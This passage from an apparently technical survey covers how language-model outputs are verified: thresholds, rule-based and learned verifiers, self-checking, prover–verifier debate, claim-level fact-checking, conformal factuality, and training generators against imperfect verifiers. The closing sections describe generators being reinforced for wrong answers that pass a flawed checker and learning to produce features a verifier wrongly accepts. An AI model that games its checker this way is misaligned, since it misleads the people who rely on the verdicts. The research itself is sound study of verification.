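Developers can prompt a general model to do this or train a specialised one. Huang and colleagues built a verifier by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes several critiques of each labelled solution and developers train it on the critiques whose verdicts match the label. A critique that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning can therefore enter the training data. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains generative verifiers without any examples of step-by-step reasoning and uses their confidence in the verdict as the score.

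### Setting the threshold

The best threshold for a score depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong solution compared with rejecting a correct one. Suppose a verifier scores 100 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones. The table shows the total harm from mistakes at three thresholds, under three assumptions about which kind of mistake is worse.

| Accept if the score is at least | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | Cost if a wrong acceptance costs 10 | Cost if a wrong rejection costs 5 |
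|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 30 | 38 | 308 | **70** |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | **30** | 120 | 110 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2 | 52 | **70** | 252 |

The best threshold for a learned verifier depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong output compared with rejecting a correct one. A program that deploys code without human review might need a threshold of 0.9, while one that selects solutions for an expert to read might use 0.5. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires a better verifier.

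Developers can also use training to discourage one kind of error more than another. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a coding agent to write tests for its own patches. The reward included a penalty of 0.5 when a test accepted a wrong patch and 0.25 when it rejected a correct one.

### When a rule is available, and when it isn't

In Gupta and Joshi's comparison on MATH-500, described earlier, the fixed filter made both kinds of error less often than the language model. This rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers were correct, the rule-based checker would accept 717 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the language model would accept 670 correct answers and 67 wrong ones.

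Rules do less well when correct answers can take many forms, and a learned verifier can accept some of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues tested this on mathematics answers that Hugging Face's rule-based checker had not accepted, about 17% of which were correct. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for the task, accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model without this training, accepted 55% of the correct answers, and 80% of those it accepted were correct.

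These results suggest using the rule first and sending only its rejections to the model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this combination raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points over the rule alone and kept precision above 98%. But the combination accepts anything that either part accepts. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, they all go to the model, so the combined false positive rate is the same as the model's. With the language model from the MATH-500 comparison, that rate would be 33.6%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't show whether a verifier will withstand a generator trained against it.

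Many tasks have no adequate rule for checking outputs. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* notes that automatic checking has focused on mathematics, code and logic puzzles because their reference answers are easy to match by rule. The paper uses generative verifiers to compare answers with references in other subjects. For open-ended work, a judge may grade an output against a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts".

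Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. The judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and missed 6.8% of those that were met. For science criteria, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. These figures measure agreement with other models, which can be wrong too. The rubric is a separate source of error, because even a perfect judge cannot correct one that leaves out something important.

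Learned verifiers can also make mistakes that an answer-matching rule would be unlikely to make. Some accept responses that are empty or have no real content.

### The problem, the generator and the verifier

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a generative verifier succeed or fail. They had 15 models check one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The verifiers saw each problem and solution but no answer key. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

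Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers recognised correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in the study wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. One likely reason is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. If it works out 23 × 47 as 1071, it will reject the correct answer, 1081. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions.

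Wrong solutions were harder to detect when they came from a stronger generator. As mentioned earlier, the verifier in this study caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers (Llama-3.1-8B) but only 17% of a strong one's (Qwen3-32B). The verifier was Qwen2.5-72B, and the task was mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues found this difference even after controlling for problem difficulty, since strong generators tend to fail on hard problems. They used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong solution per generator for each problem. In the cases they examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, which the verifier could detect. Strong generators often made a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so a verifier that looks for contradictions will miss the mistake.

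Checking helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points.

A more capable verifier is not always better at checking solutions. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions. On hard problems, the average of their accuracy on correct and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results little more than using Qwen2.5-7B. These models are now old, and a current one would solve many of the problems easily. But Zhou and colleagues found the same effect of generator strength in models trained to reason at length, and current generators are stronger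 too.

How much a verifier helps also depends on the subject. Lu and colleagues measured *verifier gain*, the precision of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. In the first section's imaginary batch of 100 outputs, precision was 84% and accuracy 60%, so the gain was 24 percentage points. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in subjects that depend on recalling facts. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but a verifier usually has to know a fact to confirm it.

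Matrix multiplication also has a fast check, contrary to what the researchers say. This randomised check multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. A language model would have to know the method and carry it out correctly, so whether a task is easy to check depends on the verifier as well as the task.

### Checking one's own work

Lu and colleagues compared how well models check their own solutions, solutions from models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Checking another family's work usually gave the largest gain, and self-checking the smallest. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

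To test whether resemblance explains this, the researchers measured how similar the written solutions of each pair of models were. Among 132 pairs of different models, the more alike their solutions were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted. This held both within and between model families, so choosing a verifier from another developer does not guarantee that it solves problems differently from the generator. The panels of judges described earlier have the same weakness when their members share mistakes.

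The gain from self-checking may also be small because newer models often check their work while solving a problem. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, a second check will find few more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Earlier optimism about self-checking rested partly on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this idea in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds. In a second setup, an exact program judged each solution and told the model only whether the solution was right.

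A short program can check solutions to all of the tasks. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-checking | Solved with an exact checker | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
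|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-checking made the results worse on every task except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its correct solutions and then replaced them with worse ones. Its verdicts on the colourings were right 72.4% of the time. Because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time.

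The exact checker helped even when it gave no feedback about what to fix. When GPT-4 was asked the same question up to 15 times, stopping once the checker accepted an answer, it solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the tasks, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliably selecting correct answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. But the study does show that answers a program can check easily can be hard for a language model to check.

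### Prover–verifier deliberation

A verifier may do better if it can challenge specific claims. *Trust but Verify* tests a protocol inspired by interactive proofs. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five supporting claims. Another model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim. The prover then defends that claim or changes its answer. The exchange lasts at most 12 verifier turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed its answer.

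The researchers measure whether accepted answers are correct more often than the rest. They do not claim the guarantee of a real interactive proof, because language models can defend false claims persuasively and miss obvious objections. They also assume that the prover is honestly defending its best answer.

In a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The system accepted answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of these were correct, compared with 52.2% of the answers it did not accept. Telling the verifier to challenge at least once before accepting had an effect like raising a threshold. The system then accepted only 65% of answers, and 89.9% of those were correct. The acceptance rate, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 84% to 73% for correct answers and from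 about 52% to 33% for wrong ones.

Acceptance was a weaker sign of accuracy when one model both made and challenged the argument. When Sonnet did both in a single response, accepted answers were 13.6 percentage points more accurate than the others, compared with 29.1 points when Haiku issued the challenges. Sonnet always accepted its own argument unless the instructions required at least one challenge.

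A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and checking whether the answers agreed, did slightly better on these questions but took more computation. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The two methods caught partly different errors. On the 107 questions where both methods indicated high confidence, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

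The verdicts became much less useful on Humanity's Last Exam, though this depended on the models.

| Prover | Verifier | Accepted answers that were correct | Other answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

With the weakest pair, an accepted answer was less likely to be correct than one the system did not accept. The researchers suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. With the middle pair, acceptance made little difference to how likely an answer was to be correct. With the strongest pair, accepted answers were more likely to be correct, but 41% of them were wrong.

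Noticing this collapse requires a set of similar questions with known answers, although *Trust but Verify* describes it as a warning sign that requires no ground truth. Calculating the percentages in the table requires knowing which answers are correct. A user without an answer key would see Haiku accept 31% of the answers but couldn't tell that these were worse than the rest.

### Whether error rates carry over to new generators

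A fixed filter's error rates can also change with the generator, as earlier sections showed for test suites and answer checkers. But if its rule is a sufficient condition for correctness, every output that passes is correct, whatever generated it. A learned verifier has no such guarantee, and its training data may not include the mistakes a new generator makes.

Mohsin and colleagues tested their agent on patches from several generators. During training, the agent received a higher reward for tests that rejected known wrong patches. Many of these were the agent's own patches with deliberately added faults, such as a changed boundary or a reversed condition. This stage of training raised the share of wrong patches that its tests rejected in a fixed collection from 73.0% to 87.4%. The tests' precision rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so most of the patches they accepted were still wrong. Precision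 also improved on three benchmarks outside the training data.

The study also gives an upper bound on the share of faulty variants a test misses. If the test catches all of M faulty variants drawn at random from one source, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 1 − 0.05^(1/M) of the faulty variants from that source, or about 3% when M is 100. The bound doesn't apply to faults from any other source, such as a new generator.

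Verifiers written as code sometimes carry over better to other models' outputs. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a system that learns small sets of executable checks from the outputs of GPT-4.1. These checks often improved verification of other models' outputs, by up to 54.4 points on a 100-point measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. Some transferred only weakly, and for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark the checks gave no gain or a slight loss.

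### Auditing a verdict

When a fixed filter rejects an output, a reader can find out why from the rule. A learned verifier that returns only a score doesn't show why. A process verifier scores each step, so a reader can at least see where the score fell and examine that step.

A learned verifier's verdict does not always follow from the reasons its critique appears to give, even when a reader can confirm that those reasons are right. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 expressions that equalled 24. It calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still rejected it. To check a verdict, a reader therefore has to check the output itself, and can use the critique to decide where to look.

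A model can also write a fixed filter. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) studies models that search for counterexamples to mathematical statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each statement. Although a model chose the rule in each program, the program applies that rule the same way every time, and people can read it.

The researchers audited the programs' decisions instead of their code. One of them, who had graduate training in the subject, judged 177 proposed counterexamples and agreed with 99 of the programs' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. The paper's "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is the share of accepted examples that were wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong examples that were accepted, was 2 of 76, or about 2.6%. Two errors among 101 acceptances are compatible with a true false-accept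 rate as high as about 7%.

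## Checking factual claims against documents, and guarantees about error rates

A factual answer in prose rarely has an answer key, but there may be documents to check it against. Most automatic fact-checkers split the response into separate claims, retrieve documents relevant to each one, judge whether the documents support it, and remove or flag unsupported claims.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." A language model splits this into three claims, about the place of birth, the year of birth and the prize. A search finds an encyclopedia article, and a learned verifier compares each claim with it. The article supports the first two claims but contradicts the third, because Curie's 1911 prize was for chemistry.

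*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a measure of accuracy. A response's FActScore is the share of its claims that are supported. Splitting sentences into claims matters because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported ones. When people checked biographies against Wikipedia, ChatGPT averaged 58%. PerplexityAI reached only 72%, although it could search the web.

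A 2024 system called SAFE extended the approach beyond biographies. As *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes it, SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims and checks the rest with up to five rounds of Google searches. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics found that the relevance step also discards many checkable claims. A later method, VeriScore, therefore extracts only verifiable claims.

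### Support and truth

FActScore measures whether a chosen source supports a claim. Such support is not necessary for a claim to be true, and it is not sufficient because the source can be wrong. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought its director "various" awards for a debut, matching a sentence in Wikipedia. But a table in Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. A checker that retrieved only the sentence would have accepted the claim. Sources also go out of date, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) warns that evidence from the wrong date can significantly affect verdicts on time-sensitive claims.

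A claim can also be true without support from the source, because the source may leave it out. Annotators marked as unsupported the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on Arbore doesn't mention this, but its article on the newspaper does. They also rejected a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, because his page did not mention it. The omission is weak evidence against the claim, since encyclopedias leave out most donations.

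A response can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. The biography scores well because every claim has support. Removing unsupported claims can create the same problem. If a response describes a small trial in which a drug worked and a larger one in which it failed, and the checker removes the larger trial because it finds no document about it, the remaining text will make the drug look effective.

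A citation doesn't show that anyone has checked the claim. In Min and colleagues' data, 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### Errors before the verdict

The verifier checks only the claims it receives, so mistakes in splitting an answer into claims can make a correct verdict useless. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks veterinary answers, researchers read 120 passages and the claims extracted from them and found problems in 11, mostly minor, including five slight changes of meaning. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that FActScore-style splitting often divides claims too finely and loses words that show who said something or how certain it is. For example, "the minister said taxes might rise" could become "taxes will rise". *Distill and Align Decomposition* describes the opposite mistake, leaving a complex claim whole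 and accepting it on evidence for only part of it.

Bad splitting also led to wrong answers in Yin's *Grading the Graders*, even though the verifier, mentioned in the first section, passed all 42 of its unit tests. The verifier was part of a mathematics system in which a language model split each problem into parts and solved them, the verifier checked the solutions, and the model combined them into an answer. Besides supplying the wrong subproblems, the model sometimes changed the answer while combining the parts, after the check. The whole system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. Yin designed the unit tests, and the verifier checked equations rather than documents, but a fact-checker has the same weakness if a model chooses which claims are checked.

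### How accurate current checkers are

LLM-AggreFact, a standard test of the judging step, contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system their company sells, which combines verdicts from three models. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best system on the public leaderboard in November 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted (81.9%) and the share of unsupported claims rejected (77.2%). A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a claim has support by about 3.6 (81.9 divided by 22.8, the percentage of unsupported claims accepted).

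Results vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. On RAGTruth, where 92% of the claims are supported, GauntletScore rejected 91% of the unsupported claims and 15% of the supported ones. About 99% of the claims it accepted were therefore supported, but so were about two thirds of those it rejected. On a set of news summaries, it rejected only 33 of the 57 that were unsupported. Many of these were accurate except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped.

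Accuracy on one kind of document may not carry over to another. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that MiniCheck-7B, a widely used checker, scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact but 50.0% on scientific claims, no better than guessing. ThinknCheck's own model fell from 78.1% to 64.7%.

Generators still make enough unsupported claims for these checks to matter. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing a document. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

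Knowing more facts also does not make a model better at keeping to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities using automated judges. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of factual questions correctly from memory, compared with 63.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the models had to answer only from a supplied document, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%.

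### Conformal factuality

A checker that scores claims needs a threshold for removing low-scoring ones, and raising it removes true claims along with false ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose a threshold that keeps the share of responses containing a false claim below a target, such as 10%. The method, *conformal factuality*, requires calibration responses whose claims someone has already labelled correct or incorrect.

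Suppose the system keeps every claim that scores above a threshold. One calibration response has four claims, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. The threshold must be at least 0.6 to remove the false claim, and that also removes the true claim at 0.3. The response's own score, r, is the lowest threshold at which every retained claim is correct, so here r is 0.6. In general, r is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible threshold if every claim is true.

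The method calculates r for each of n calibration responses, sorts the results from smallest to largest and uses the k-th smallest as the cut-off for new responses, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error target. With 99 calibration responses and a target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

This works because a new response's r, though unknown, is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 values (ignoring ties), provided the response comes from the same source as the calibration responses. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it is no greater than the cut-off, so the cut-off removes every false claim.

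The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration responses and the new one is equally likely. It works for any claim scores, even random ones, but with random scores the system would have to delete far more true claims to meet the target.

In tests with GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by how many of five further responses to the same prompt also contained it. This is an agreement method, like semantic entropy. On biographies, filtering removed around half the claims and raised the share of responses with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, it removed about a quarter of the claims and raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

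#### What the guarantee covers

The 10% error rate is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of questions concern famous people and 20% concern obscure ones. If 2% of filtered answers about famous people contain a false claim and 42% of those about obscure people do, the overall error rate is 10% and the guarantee holds. But someone who asks only about obscure people will get false claims in 42% of answers.

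The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a user normally has only one. With 99 calibration responses and a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off's true success rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments used only 25 calibration responses at a time, and the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about nine points, partly because the test sets were equally small.

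"Correct" here means correct according to the calibration labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google, and counted subjective statements as correct. If labellers accept a common myth, claims that repeat it will count as correct, and the guarantee will still hold relative to those labels. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the method also assumes a response is factual exactly when each of its claims is. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover misleading omissions, including those the filter creates.

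#### Meeting the target by deleting everything

A filter that deletes every claim meets any factuality target, because an empty response contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two older models on three sets of questions, using a system that searched for documents in several steps. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of filtered responses contained no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 10% to 51% of responses had any claims left after filtering.

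The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Target | Claims kept | Responses with any claims left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
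| TriviaQA | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

A stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions it mostly produced empty answers. About 28% of the non-empty answers that remained after the strictest filter still contained an unsupported claim, although the system met its 5% target when empty answers were counted.

These figures are rough because each dataset had only 60 questions. The model that wrote the answers also produced the labels, so the guarantee was relative to that model's own assessment of what the documents supported.

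Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting how many responses are non-empty and how accurate those responses are. They also measure whether the remaining text has enough correct information to answer the question, since a filter might keep a few true but trivial claims. Better scoring would reduce the losses, and it need not take much computation. In their tests, small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another did at least as well as language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

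#### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter when exchangeability fails, by calibrating it on claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to responses from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of responses with no false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they kept few true claims, and their advantage did not hold consistently when other models wrote the responses.

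In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. When they added similar false claims to the calibration set, the filter met its target again, as long as the calibration set had at least as large a share of them as the test set, but it returned many more empty responses. In practice, nobody knows in advance what share of false claims to expect.

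The guarantee therefore no longer applies when a company switches to a new generator or users start asking about a new subject. Restoring it requires new labelled responses from the changed system.

### Bounds for narrower groups

One remedy for a misleading average is to calibrate each group separately, for example with one cut-off for famous people and another for obscure ones. Each group then needs its own labelled responses. A 10% target requires at least nine per group, and a 1% target requires at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a k larger than n, and the only safe choice is to delete everything.

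Another approach measures a model's accuracy on a precisely defined group of questions, without changing its answers. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) does this with knowledge graphs, databases that record facts as links between things, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. The paper defines 50 groups of general questions, each starting from a particular entity, and nine groups of medical questions. The questions in one medical group ask which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. For each group, a program draws random questions and gives the model relevant passages, sometimes shuffled or mixed with distracting ones. It then checks the model's answers against the graph.

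The result is a statistical certificate, an interval that contains the model's true accuracy on the group with at least a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Chaudhary and colleagues use the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. Suppose the model answers 95 of 100 independently drawn questions correctly. The lower end of the interval is the accuracy at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of scoring 95 or more, and the upper end is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring 95 or less. The interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. Even if all 100 answers were correct, the lower end would be 96.4%.

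This certificate concerns a rate and can be wrong, unlike the certificates in the first section, which establish a particular claim. If someone issues 50 certificates at 95% confidence, two or three may be wrong about the true accuracy. Each certificate also applies only to questions drawn the way the program draws them, and real users may ask different ones.

Smaller groups make the bounds more relevant to a particular user, but they cannot show whether a particular answer is true. If a question is about a rare disease and requires reading a long document, it belongs to at least two groups. The model may have a different error rate on each, and neither rate shows whether its answer to this question is wrong.

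## What happens when a model is trained against its checker

Developers use verifiers to train generators as well as to check them. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the generator writes several answers to each question, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and an algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce the accepted answers.

Suppose a generator gives four answers to 23 × 47, and the verifier is the remainder test from the first section, which accepts any answer that leaves 1 when divided by 9. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer's reward r with the rest of its group by calculating an *advantage*:

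A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

| Answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1081 | accept | 1 | +1 | correct |
| 1801 | accept | 1 | +1 | wrong |
| 1082 | reject | 0 | −1 | wrong |
| 1071 | reject | 0 | −1 | wrong |

The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, so it reinforces 1801 as strongly as 1081. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the question.

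Training also changes the verifier's error rate, even though the verifier's rule stays the same. Suppose that at the start 20% of answers are correct, 8% are wrong but pass, and 72% are wrong and fail. The false positive rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. If training removes the answers that fail and keeps the others in proportion, 71% of answers end up correct. The other 29% are wrong but pass, so the false positive rate is now 100%.

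In this example the final accuracy equals the verifier's original precision, which is also the highest accuracy that sampling until an answer passes can reach. But training can also change the proportions among accepted answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which the most common of several correct answers eventually displaces the others. The same mathematics applies to any answers that a verifier always accepts. If a wrong answer that passes starts out more common than the correct one, the generator could end up always giving the wrong one.

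### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. As before, T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and p the share of answers that are correct. Correct answers then earn T on average and wrong ones earn F, so the average over all answers is pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting this average leaves

- (1 − p)(T − F) for correct answers
- −p(T − F) for wrong answers

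The gap between them is T − F. Since the false negative rate is 1 − T, this equals

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

which statisticians call Youden's index. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of correct answers therefore grows at the rate

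η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is a setting that controls the size of each update. The rate is zero when p is zero, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the generator never produces.

Learning slows as J falls and stops when J is zero, because correct and wrong answers then earn the same average reward. When J is negative, wrong answers earn more and accuracy declines. For any J above zero, the mathematical model predicts that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, so noise affects only how long this takes. With perfect verdicts, doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining error to a quarter, but if the verifier rejects any correct answers, doubling the time cuts the error only to a half.

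Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and found the predicted reversal at J = 0. But real training stops after a limited time. According to Gupta and Joshi, with J at 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Developers also often penalise a generator for moving far from its original behaviour, and with that penalty, random errors can lower the final accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

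#### Flipping the rewards

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much noise training can tolerate. The researchers reversed the reward for every answer to a random 40% of mathematics questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed half the rewards, making J zero, training failed.

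Llama-3.1-8B was far less robust. With rewards reversed on 30% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although the theory predicts only slower learning at J = 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training. They suggest that a solution with a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding it does little harm. When they rewarded Qwen only for using phrases common in reasoning, without checking answers, its accuracy reached 70.2% before its responses grew too long and accuracy fell. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds that noisy rewards do less harm when a model is already good at the task.

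Qwen's results may therefore reflect its earlier training more than RLVR. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. That model could reproduce the rest of a problem from the first 60% of its text for more than half of the MATH-500 problems, which suggests it had seen the test. In their survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

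Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why sometimes reversing a whole group of rewards still leaves a useful signal. Changing every reward r to 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, an advantage of A becomes (1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A on average, which has the same sign as A when e is below one half.

Qwen3 8B was trained on MBPP, with unit tests as the verifier. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the average score on held-out problems by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

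Reversing the results for 10% of individual programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing the results for 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Lv and colleagues had expected individual reversals to matter less. Two verifiers with the same J can therefore have different effects, depending on how their errors are distributed within a group.

#### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the answer key rose. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss over five mathematics benchmarks of 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

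The wrong answers in the key were ones the model had given, not random reversals, so the model earned a reward whenever it repeated such a mistake. Gupta and Joshi use this difference to explain why the study disagrees with the more optimistic ones. The effect still varies between models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most frequent mistake and found that Qwen models still improved on new questions, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions.

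### Errors a model can learn to produce

A verifier's error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the output, such as its format or a particular word. A generator can learn to produce that feature, so the error rate can change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by planting flaws in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

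| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
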